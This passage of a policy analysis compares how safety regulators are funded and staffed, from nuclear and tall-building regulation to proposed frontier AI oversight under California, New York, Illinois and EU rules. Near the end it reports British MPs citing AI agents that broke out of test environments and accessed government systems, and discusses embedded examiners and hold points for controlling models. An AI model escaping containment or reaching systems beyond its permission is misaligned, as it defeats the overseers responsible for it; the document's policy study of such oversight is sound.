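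For the 2027 financial year, the White House proposed more cuts at the NRC, reducing its appropriations by 8.1 per cent and its workforce by 196 posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The proposal would also cut the inspector general's budget by 24.2 per cent. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the NRC had lost 510 people in 16 months and hired 59, which he called "an unsustainable dynamic".

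The agency's defenders reply that its reviews have become faster. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece, reports that the NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300 small reactor in 14 months, compared with an original estimate of 36 for such a review. It also quotes the GAO's finding that most people it interviewed weren't worried about safety or delays, and reports that new hires outnumbered departures by spring 2026. During an earlier rush of applications, the NRC grew to about 4,000 employees by 2010 and still took nearly four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

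This is good evidence that the NRC's procedures used to be slow and that more staff did not fix them, but much weaker evidence that the agency can now manage with fewer. Officials told the GAO that efficiency measures could save about 300 posts, well below the number lost. According to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*, Crowell also pointed out that the NRC had been reviewing applications almost one at a time and would find it harder to handle several different technologies at once. A fast approval also does not show whether the reviewers missed a flaw, which might not become apparent until the reactor has run for years.

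Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the commission had five members again by March 2026 and that its new chairman, Ho Nieh, stressed that it remained an independent regulator. He also defined success as "shovels in the ground", an odd measure for an agency that must sometimes refuse licenses. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) describes a restructuring that joins licensing and inspection teams so that one group is responsible for each project. This could help inspectors understand the safety case, but they would also have to find fault with their colleagues' approvals.

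In October the NRC finished its first major change to the reactor rules under the executive order. Companies may now reuse test data from reactor projects run by the energy and defence departments. Critics feared this would weaken independent review, but the NRC says it will still examine every application itself, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Reusing good data saves time without lowering the standard, but NRC staff must be able to tell whether data from a small military reactor apply to a large commercial one. Crowell says the agency has been losing its most senior people.

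### Tall buildings and the shortage of engineers

England's Building Safety Regulator could charge for its work but couldn't find enough people to do it. Parliament created it within HSE after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people. The regulator covers residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Owners of occupied towers have to write a safety case report, which the regulator assesses. Since October 2023, developers have also needed its approval before they start building a tower or make major changes to an existing one.

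The regulator charges applicants an hourly rate, initially £144, and passes on the cost of outside specialists. It aimed to decide applications for new buildings within 12 weeks. In its first year it received about 1,000 applications for building work and approved roughly 150. By the summer of 2025, decisions on new buildings commonly took around nine months, and about 150 applications covering more than 33,000 homes were still undecided.

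An hourly charge can't clear a backlog like this by itself. Suppose a regulator has 20 fire engineers who can each spend 1,200 hours a year on applications, and each application takes 100 hours. They can finish 240 a year, so if 400 arrive, 160 are left over. At £150 an hour, the regulator earns £3.6 million. Doubling the charge would raise that to £7.2 million, but the regulator would still finish only 240 applications a year until it hired more engineers. It also earns nothing from applications it has no time to read, so a regulator funded by hourly charges may be short of money when it needs to expand.

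Fire engineers and qualified building inspectors were already scarce. The regulator borrowed many of its reviewers from councils and fire services, which needed the same people for their own work. It also blamed developers for applications that didn't show how a building would meet the rules. Developers complained that the regulator hadn't explained clearly enough what it wanted. Both complaints are plausible, and each bad application took hours that the specialists could have spent on a good one.

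A House of Lords committee that examined the regulator in 2025 supported stricter control of tall buildings but called the delays unacceptable. It wanted quicker procedures for minor work, clearer guidance, and long-term funding to train inspectors and fire engineers. The committee was also concerned that slow approvals were delaying the removal of dangerous cladding. A shortage of experts at a regulator can therefore leave people in unsafe buildings for longer.

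In June 2025 the government appointed Andy Roe, a former head of the London Fire Brigade, to lead the regulator, promised more than 100 extra staff, and set up a team that would review new applications with its own specialists. By early 2026 the regulator had decided most of the old applications for new buildings, though work on existing towers moved more slowly. The extra staff, the new team and better applications all came at about the same time, so it is hard to say which helped most, and a falling backlog doesn't show that the decisions were right.

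The regulator left HSE in January 2026 and became a separate body under the housing ministry. The move can't explain the improvement, because most of it came earlier. After Piper Alpha, Lord Cullen recommended the opposite kind of move, and offshore safety went from the department that promoted oil production to HSE. The housing ministry wants 1.5 million new homes built in England, so a minister under pressure to meet that target has a reason to want quick approvals. The regulator makes its own decisions on individual buildings, but its budget and leaders now depend on that ministry.

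### Recruiting nuclear inspectors in Britain

Britain's ONR also needs people the industry wants. Its inspectors usually join mid-career, because a graduate can't easily tell an experienced operator that its safety case is wrong. ONR has about 700 staff and has advertised inspectors' jobs at around £80,000 a year, a good salary in most of Britain. But specialists can also work for the companies building new power stations or for the navy's submarine programme.

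A shortage of inspectors helped to shape ONR. In 2008 its predecessor, part of HSE, had too few for the reactors that the government hoped to build. A review by the government adviser Tim Stone recommended giving the nuclear regulator more freedom over pay and recruitment, and in 2014 ONR became a public corporation outside the civil service. It still has to take account of government pay policy, although industry pays almost all of its costs.

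This restriction saves very little money. If ONR had to pay 100 specialists an extra £20,000 each to match what companies offer, it would cost £2 million a year, which is less than two days' electricity sales from a 1,000-megawatt reactor at the price used earlier. The companies would pay this through their fees, and they would probably lose more from a few weeks' delay to a single large project. Ministers may fear that other public employees would demand the same, but that is a real political problem unrelated to the cost of nuclear safety.

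Higher pay at ONR could also attract people from the companies that write safety cases. If the country has only 50 experts in a type of reactor, the regulator and the operators can't both employ 40 of them. Paying more helps the regulator immediately, but the country gets more experts only by training them, which takes years.

The Nuclear Regulatory Task Force, which reviewed British nuclear regulation in 2025, identified a lack of skilled people as one of the problems. But most of its 47 recommendations aimed to make the system simpler and less cautious. For example, it proposed a single commission to coordinate decisions when several regulators cover the same project. The government accepted the recommendations in principle in November 2025 and aimed to complete the changes within two years. Removing duplicate reviews would free some specialists for more useful work. But it would not help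 much with a new type of reactor that few people in Britain understand, and deciding which reviews are unnecessary also takes expertise.

### Protecting budgets, pay and leaders

Governments have several ways to protect a regulator's money and staff, but each has a weakness.

| Protection | What it should prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Budget set for several years | A cut soon after an unpopular decision | Inflation or extra duties use up the money |
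| Fees set by a formula in law | Bargaining with companies or ministers over income | The regulator still needs permission to spend |
| Reserve of unspent fees | Dismissals when income falls for a year or two | The government takes the reserve, or it grows too large |
| Freedom over pay | Specialists leaving for industry | Managers don't use it, or the country has too few specialists |
| Fixed terms for leaders | Dismissal for an unwelcome decision | A court or new law removes the protection |
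| Audit for the legislature | Waste and hidden shortages | Nobody acts on the findings |

The OECD argues that multi-year budgets can insulate a regulator from politically motivated changes, but they help only if the government has to keep to them. Peru sets three-year budgets for its regulators, but only the first year is binding. Inflation can also reduce the value of a binding budget. If a regulator receives £50 million a year for five years and prices rise by 3 per cent annually, the last payment will buy about 11 per cent less than the first.

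Latvia's utilities regulator charges a fee fixed in legislation. It keeps any surplus for later years, up to 25 per cent of fee revenue, and returns the rest by reducing companies' payments. Under the same rule, a regulator that collected £40 million a year could hold £10 million in reserve. If its income then fell to £36 million, it could keep all its staff for two and a half years while it looked for savings or asked for a higher fee.

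Ireland's utilities regulator, which also oversees petroleum safety, has more freedom because it sets its own budget without approval from parliament or ministers. Each year it includes a contingency fund for costs such as legal challenges and safety case work. The national auditor checks its accounts and reports to a parliamentary committee. This is a good model for a safety regulator, because it can pay for an unexpectedly difficult review without first asking a minister. It would be riskier without the audit, since neither parliament nor ministers approve the budget. There is no good evidence yet that either the Latvian or the Irish arrangement leads to better decisions.

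A researcher could test whether budget protections work by finding cases in which a safety regulator refused something its government wanted, then following its budget for the next three years. If regulators with annual budgets suffered larger cuts than similar regulators with multi-year budgets, this would be good evidence for multi-year budgets. The researcher would need many countries to find enough refusals, and would have to allow for general spending cuts. A regulator that fears cuts might never refuse, so the researcher should also look for projects where staff advised refusal and their leaders overruled them.

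The closest evidence on fixed terms comes from central banks. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found that industrial countries with more legally independent central banks had lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence made little difference, but inflation was higher where governments often replaced central bank governors. This suggests that fixed terms matter only where governments respect them. Safety has no monthly figure like inflation, so a similar study of nuclear regulators would be difficult.

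All the regulators in the OECD's 2021 survey faced some outside evaluation of their spending, so the survey can't show what would happen without it. The American record suggests that audits are better at revealing problems than solving them. In 2023 the GAO found that the NRC hadn't checked whether its recruitment incentives worked. Three years later it found that the NRC had no measures for judging its new powers. The legislature could make audits more effective by requiring a regulator to publish its vacancies in each specialism every quarter and explain publicly why it hasn't used a power to fill them.

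The strongest evidence is for giving regulators freedom over pay. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) describes an experiment in Mexico in which the government advertised the same job, working in poor districts, at 5,000 pesos a month in some randomly chosen places and 3,750 in others. The higher wage attracted applicants who did better on tests of ability, and more of those who received an offer accepted it. Nuclear engineers may respond differently, since they already earn well and may care more about interesting work or where they live, but the result makes it unlikely that pay is irrelevant.

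The NRC could test fairly cheaply whether higher pay helps it recruit and keep skilled staff, using powers Congress has already given it. It could offer higher pay for a random half of its hard-to-fill jobs and normal pay for the rest. As in the proposed trial of certifiers, about 170 offers in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise in acceptances from 50 to 65 per cent. The agency should also follow the new employees for several years to see whether they stay. It should give both groups old safety analyses whose flaws experts already know, to check whether the people hired at higher pay find more of the flaws.

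## Frontier AI: who would certify and who would pay

Few governments have AI inspectors, so few risk losing them to industry. As of December 2026, three American states and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable models. Neither the United States nor Britain has a national law of this kind. Britain has a respected testing institute but cannot make companies use it. Proposals for stronger regulation appeared throughout the year, including three from people who run the companies it would regulate.

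### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report on every new frontier model before release. They must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

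*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea as trusting companies to design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the expertise, while government bodies verify their claims. So far California relies more on trust than on verification. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as a developer's failure to follow its own framework. That maximum is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company covered. No official has to decide whether the framework is good enough. Braithwaite's scheme also gave company-written rules legal force, but only after a regulator had approved them. Without that approval, a developer can protect itself by promising less, since a vague promise is hard to break.

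New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of California's wording. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further reporting rules. The attorney general can seek up to $3 million for a repeated violation. The office is closer to a regulator than anything California has, but it won't approve frameworks or releases either.

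Illinois's SB 315 also relies on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It probably requires a yearly audit by an independent third party as well. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, lists such an audit among the requirements it draws from the three state laws, and California and New York do not require one.

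Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more Californian laws in 2026. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. These laws help create a market for verifiers but do not seem to require frontier developers to hire one. In November an expert panel convened by Newsom recommended making independent testing compulsory.

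The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, must assess and reduce that risk. Most large developers have signed a code of practice that explains how. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way. Under the code, a developer sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. Independent evaluators normally also test the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test models itself, fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

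| Regime | Who writes the safety document | Who checks compliance | Who checks adequacy | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developer | Attorney general, using published documents and reports | Nobody has this duty | Developer |
| New York, from January 2027 | Developer | New state office and attorney general | Nobody has this duty | Developer |
| Illinois | Developer | State, and probably a yearly outside auditor | Nobody has this duty | Developer |
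| European Union | Developer | AI Office, usually with outside evaluators | AI Office | Commission, within the EU market |

None of these laws requires a full safety case. A developer might promise in its framework to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards above a certain score, without arguing that a model below that score is safe enough. The European model report comes closest because it must contain a justification, but the developer can release the model before anyone accepts the report. The EU therefore has a form of regulated self-assessment, while the American states have something between that and self-declaration.

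The American federal government mostly relies on cooperation. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models when developers agree. But the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers can't prepare for an unpublished standard, and the public can't tell whether officials blocked a model for safety or political reasons.

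Britain has been moving towards an AI law for two years but has not passed one. In January 2025 the government said it would soon consult on binding rules and give its AI safety institute a statutory footing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), still relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help, but he did not announce a duty to accept it (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Australia may move sooner. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the Australian government announced mandatory safety requirements on 10 November, with independent evaluation and a new regulator to enforce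 them.

### Six proposals

OpenAI published its federal blueprint in June 2026. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes his plan and suggests changes to it. ARI's blueprint relies more on government examiners. Newsom's panel reported on 18 November, as did the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Twelve days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of Anthropic, set out five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded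 evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

| Proposal | Who would test and inspect | Who would set the standard | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI and outside assessors | Congress and CAISI | Developer |
| Hassabis | Standards body, up to 30 days before release | Standards body | Nobody at first; taking part would later become a condition of American release |
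| ARI | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by accredited verifiers | Government | Government, with quick review by a court |
| Newsom's panel | Licensed auditors | California | California, in an emergency |
| British MPs | Independent evaluators | Ministers, advised by AISI | A new regulator |
| Amodei | Government or approved third parties, and embedded evaluators | Government | Government, including during training and internal use |

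### Whether a regulator should be able to refuse

OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend changes, but not to approve or block them. The developer would make the release decision, publish the findings and explain its response. OpenAI argues that a young institution should take on duties gradually as it gains staff, and that several sources of expertise are better than a single gatekeeper. England's experience with tall buildings supports the point about staff, because a regulator that must approve everything before it has enough experts can halt an industry.

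OpenAI writes that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation, but its plan leaves each release decision to the lab that built the model. Publishing the findings would put some pressure on a reckless company, but it would not help much if the dangerous details were secret or the company thought a competitor was about to release something better.

The deadline in OpenAI's plan is a bigger weakness. If CAISI failed to finish an evaluation in time, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose CAISI can evaluate 12 models a year and developers submit 20. Eight would go out without a finished evaluation, regardless of their risk. A government that wanted fewer evaluations could cut CAISI's budget. A short extension for safety questions that arise late, as in drug approvals, would help, provided that a shortage of staff did not count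 as a safety finding.

Amodei wants the authorities to be able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that this power would follow a clear procedure and cover training and internal use as well as release. The authorities could also stop a model that reached a certain level of ability without matching security and safety measures. The proposal is more credible because these rules could delay Anthropic's own products. But Anthropic might be able to afford them more easily than a new competitor could, so legislators should judge the rules on their merits rather than trust the company's motives.

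Some politicians think a regulator with the power to refuse approval is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. A ban would still need a regulator to inspect models and decide which ones were too powerful.

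The disagreement about blocking is partly about who bears the burden of proof. Under ARI's plan, officials could halt a dangerous activity at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. That limit is sensible for an emergency power, but it puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a safety case puts it on the developer. To address this, ARI would also make developers write stopping conditions into their frameworks. If the two sides disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would stop until they resolved it. This rule would probably matter more than the emergency power, because evidence of imminent harm may come too late.

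A regulator's power to stop a model is also limited once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can copy them and no regulator can recall every copy. A regulator can therefore stop such a model effectively only before its release. For this reason, the British MPs list irreversible release as a separate gap in the law.

### How long a decision should take

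Hassabis would give reviewers up to 30 days. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case worked on it part-time, and could have finished in about 13 full working days each. Thirty days might therefore be enough for a team that was ready to start and had all the documents, but it would be too short if the team had to wait for new tests. Britain's nuclear inspectors typically allow three months for a decision.

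Amodei suggests a waiting period that could provide some of this time. After training a much more capable model, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve its successor, and the authorities could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself. Mynavi News reports that the company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend). These trials are useful, but a company can abandon a voluntary delay when a competitor catches up.

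### Who should do the checking

The ARI proposal separates compliance from adequacy more clearly than the others do. The government could eventually share the work of compliance reviews with private verifiers, but only government examiners could judge adequacy, meaning whether a framework meets the federal standards. Adequacy reviews would also help shape the next standards, so letting private firms conduct those reviews would give the firms a say in policy.

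The government would phase in the private verifiers, conducting every examination itself at first. Once it judged that enough competent verifiers existed for a type of risk, each developer would face one examination by the government and another by an accredited verifier of the developer's choice. Later, the government could assign a second verifier in place of its own examiners, but it would always conduct some of the examinations.

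With two examiners, the government can notice leniency. If the verifiers that developers choose report three serious problems per examination and the assigned ones report nine, the government should investigate the difference. This applies the main lesson of the Gujarat trial while still letting developers choose one examiner. But it needs many experts, because six developers, each examined twice in each of ARI's five areas of risk, would require 60 examinations per cycle.

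Rif Saurous of METR told Californian senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Newsom's panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself. Gillian Hadfield sat on that panel, although the regulatory markets she proposed in 2023 would have let companies choose their private regulators.

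ARI models its own examiners on those of the Federal Reserve, which keeps teams permanently assigned to the largest American banks. Such a team could watch how a developer makes decisions, attend meetings and notice when people stop following a procedure. But examiners may start to think like the developer's staff. A 2009 study for the New York Fed, led by David Beim of Columbia University, found that the New York Fed's examiners had been too deferential to banks before the financial crisis. ARI would rotate its teams and restrict moves between examiners and developers. These are good precautions, but rotation would mean that examiners have to leave when they have just learned how a company works.

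Under the British MPs' proposal, according to the Society for Computers & Law, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would provide technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. Separating the experts from the enforcer could help AISI keep its good relations with developers, whose engineers may talk more freely to researchers than to someone who can shut down their project. A serious drawback is that a regulator unable to judge AISI's advice would have to accept it, much as the Nimrod's project team accepted reports it had not read carefully. If the regulator hired enough experts to avoid this, it would probably take some of them from AISI.

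### Who would pay

Britain's AISI is tax-funded and has a much larger budget than its American counterpart, CAISI. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, and reports that CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Other accounts put CAISI's budget at $15 million. The difference could come from counting different years or including money from elsewhere in the Commerce Department, but nobody has published a breakdown that explains it, so the Associated Press figure of $10 million is safer to use.

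Either sum is too small for the jobs people want CAISI to do. If an examiner costs $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, five examiners at each of six developers would cost $15 million a year, not counting the work of writing standards and testing models. OpenAI wants Congress to appropriate enough money and let CAISI offer competitive pay. Its blueprint is right about pay, but a hostile government can cut an appropriation more easily than any other kind of funding.

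New York has chosen a levy. Its new office can charge large frontier developers a pro rata share of its running costs, much as the Department of Financial Services already charges banks and insurers. The effect depends on how the office divides the bill. Suppose it spends $10 million a year and five developers earn $100 billion between them. Equal shares would be $2 million each, or 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. If the office divided the bill by revenue, that company would pay $50,000 and one earning $50 billion would pay $5 million. Revenue seems fairer. Given the dispute over the EU's fee on large online platforms, the office should publish its formula before it sends a bill.

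In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called £10 million of support for existing regulators "clearly insufficient" compared with developers' revenue. The committee suggested that ministers consider a one-off or recurring levy on the industry, but they have not introduced one.

Hassabis's model would take industry funding further, since an industry-funded body would also run the tests. FINRA, which is funded by the industry it regulates, has a mixed record. A 2009 review for its board found that it had missed warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud, but the SEC, a government agency, missed repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff's larger one. FINRA spreads its costs over more than 3,000 firms, while an AI body might have only six members. One member's threat to leave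 would therefore matter much more until the law made membership compulsory.

Nguyen and colleagues want the people who define "safe" and "tested" to receive no industry money. They compare companies funding their own evaluators to banks paying the agencies that rated their securities before 2008. Under their proposal, companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and independent institutions would carry out the evaluations. Companies would also commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either one.

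The comparison with credit ratings is a strong argument against letting developers choose their evaluators. It is a weaker argument against a compulsory levy, because issuers of securities could switch rating agencies, while developers could not avoid the levy. But setting standards is the cheapest part of the system, so keeping industry money out of it would cost taxpayers little. A team of 30 at the same $500,000 each would need $15 million a year. Private donations would be less reliable than public funding, since some large donors to AI safety have also invested in AI companies.

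Newsom's panel suggests adding a surcharge to the fees that developers pay auditors and spending the money on CalCompute, a public computing service. The surcharge would add more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a quick one, and none of the money would go to supervising the auditors. A levy on revenue would raise the money without discouraging audits.

### How AI differs from older industries

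AI companies are so rich that cost recovery should be easier than in almost any other sector. If six developers each spent $5 billion a year on training, a levy of 0.2 per cent would raise $60 million, or six times CAISI's budget. But their wealth also makes fixed fines a weak deterrent and gives them more money for lobbying. These problems favour a levy set by a formula in law, a reserve in case a payer leaves, and penalties that grow with revenue, as they do in the EU.

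Frontier models also change much faster than reactors. A developer may alter a model's training, tools or safeguards many times in a year, and a certificate for the old version is little evidence about the new one. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result. This would fit the pace of development, but checking processes can easily turn into checking paperwork. It would be better for developers to sort changes by possible harm, as British nuclear sites do, and for the regulator to approve the sorting procedure and examine the most dangerous changes.

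The tests are immature. Nguyen and colleagues write that benchmarks stop being useful as models master them, and that evaluators often leave out how uncertain their results are. Suppose a model fails all 50 attempts at a dangerous task. If the attempts are independent, its true success rate could still be nearly 6 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, someone who tried another 50 times would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A seemingly strict rule that passes any model with no successes in 50 attempts would therefore provide little evidence that a model is safe.

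Making today's tests a permanent legal pass mark would therefore be a mistake. ARI would update its standards regularly but never let them fall below the previous level of safety. This is meant to stop companies from weakening their promises, but the rule is hard to enforce when nobody can measure safety precisely. A regulator might keep a useless test because removing it would look like lowering the standard. It would be better to require a written safety argument, publish the main doubts about it, and let the regulator replace any test that no longer measures the danger.

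Expertise is also unusually concentrated in the companies. ARI thinks the government is more likely to lack capacity than competence, which seems optimistic, since safety regulators struggle to hire engineers. The careers of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify* show how small the field is. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published the report, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and another to the Californian office that receives reports under SB 53. Dean Ball, an adviser on the report who had proposed private governance of AI, had moved to OpenAI.

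OpenAI suggests that AI engineers work temporarily in government. This would bring in skills quickly, but there are so few developers that an engineer on leave from one would always be examining either their employer or a competitor. Nguyen and colleagues propose a better use of borrowed engineers, in which companies could lend staff to build shared testing tools while professional evaluators with their own career path did the judging. The regulator would still have to pay those evaluators enough to keep them, so it should be free to set salaries from the start.

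The largest difference is that an AI model can cause harm before anyone sells it. The British MPs mention AI agents that have already broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. A review just before public release would come too late to prevent such accidents. OpenAI's blueprint would require an evaluation at that point, though it also includes periodic reviews of internal use by outside assessors. ARI, Amodei and the MPs would apply safety rules earlier.

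Hold points like those in nuclear licensing would suit this problem. A developer could be required to get permission before starting a very large training run, giving the new model tools and internet access inside the company, using it to build its successor, and releasing it. The developer could expand one safety case as it learned more about the model, since requiring a full case at every stage would be slow. The argument for starting a training run would have to rely on predictions. Embedded examiners could check that the developer had not passed a hold point without permission.

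Embedded examiners would also create a new security risk. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Its security would have to be at least as good as the developers', which is another reason a $10 million budget is too small. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily, so it should soon be clear whether they find problems that outside tests miss.

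### One national law or several

Although they come from rivals, the proposals would all have someone outside the company examine its models. None of OpenAI, ARI or Amodei would give a developer blanket protection from lawsuits for passing. In America, the proposals' sharpest disagreements are over the power to block a model and what would happen to state laws.

OpenAI wants federal law to replace state rules on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive system exists. A developer could then follow one set of requirements, and scarce experts would not have to repeat reviews in several states. ARI would accept compliance with a federal rule in place of a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas.

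The case for a single regulator is good if it has the money, staff and authority to do the job, but Congress has provided none of these on the necessary scale. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, and that Democrats may push it forward after they take control of both houses in January 2027, though President Trump would probably respond coolly. If Congress replaced the state laws but kept CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, New York's office would lose most of its purpose before anyone learned whether it worked.
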